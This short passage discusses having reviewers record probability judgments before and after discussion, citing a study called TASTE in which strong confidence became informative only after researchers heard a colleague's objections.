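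If reviewers each record a probability before they talk to each other, their judgments stay independent and it is possible to measure how often they err on the same cases. A second probability, recorded after discussion, may be the better guide to which approvals to trust, since in TASTE strong confidence became clearly informative only after researchers had heard a colleague's objections.
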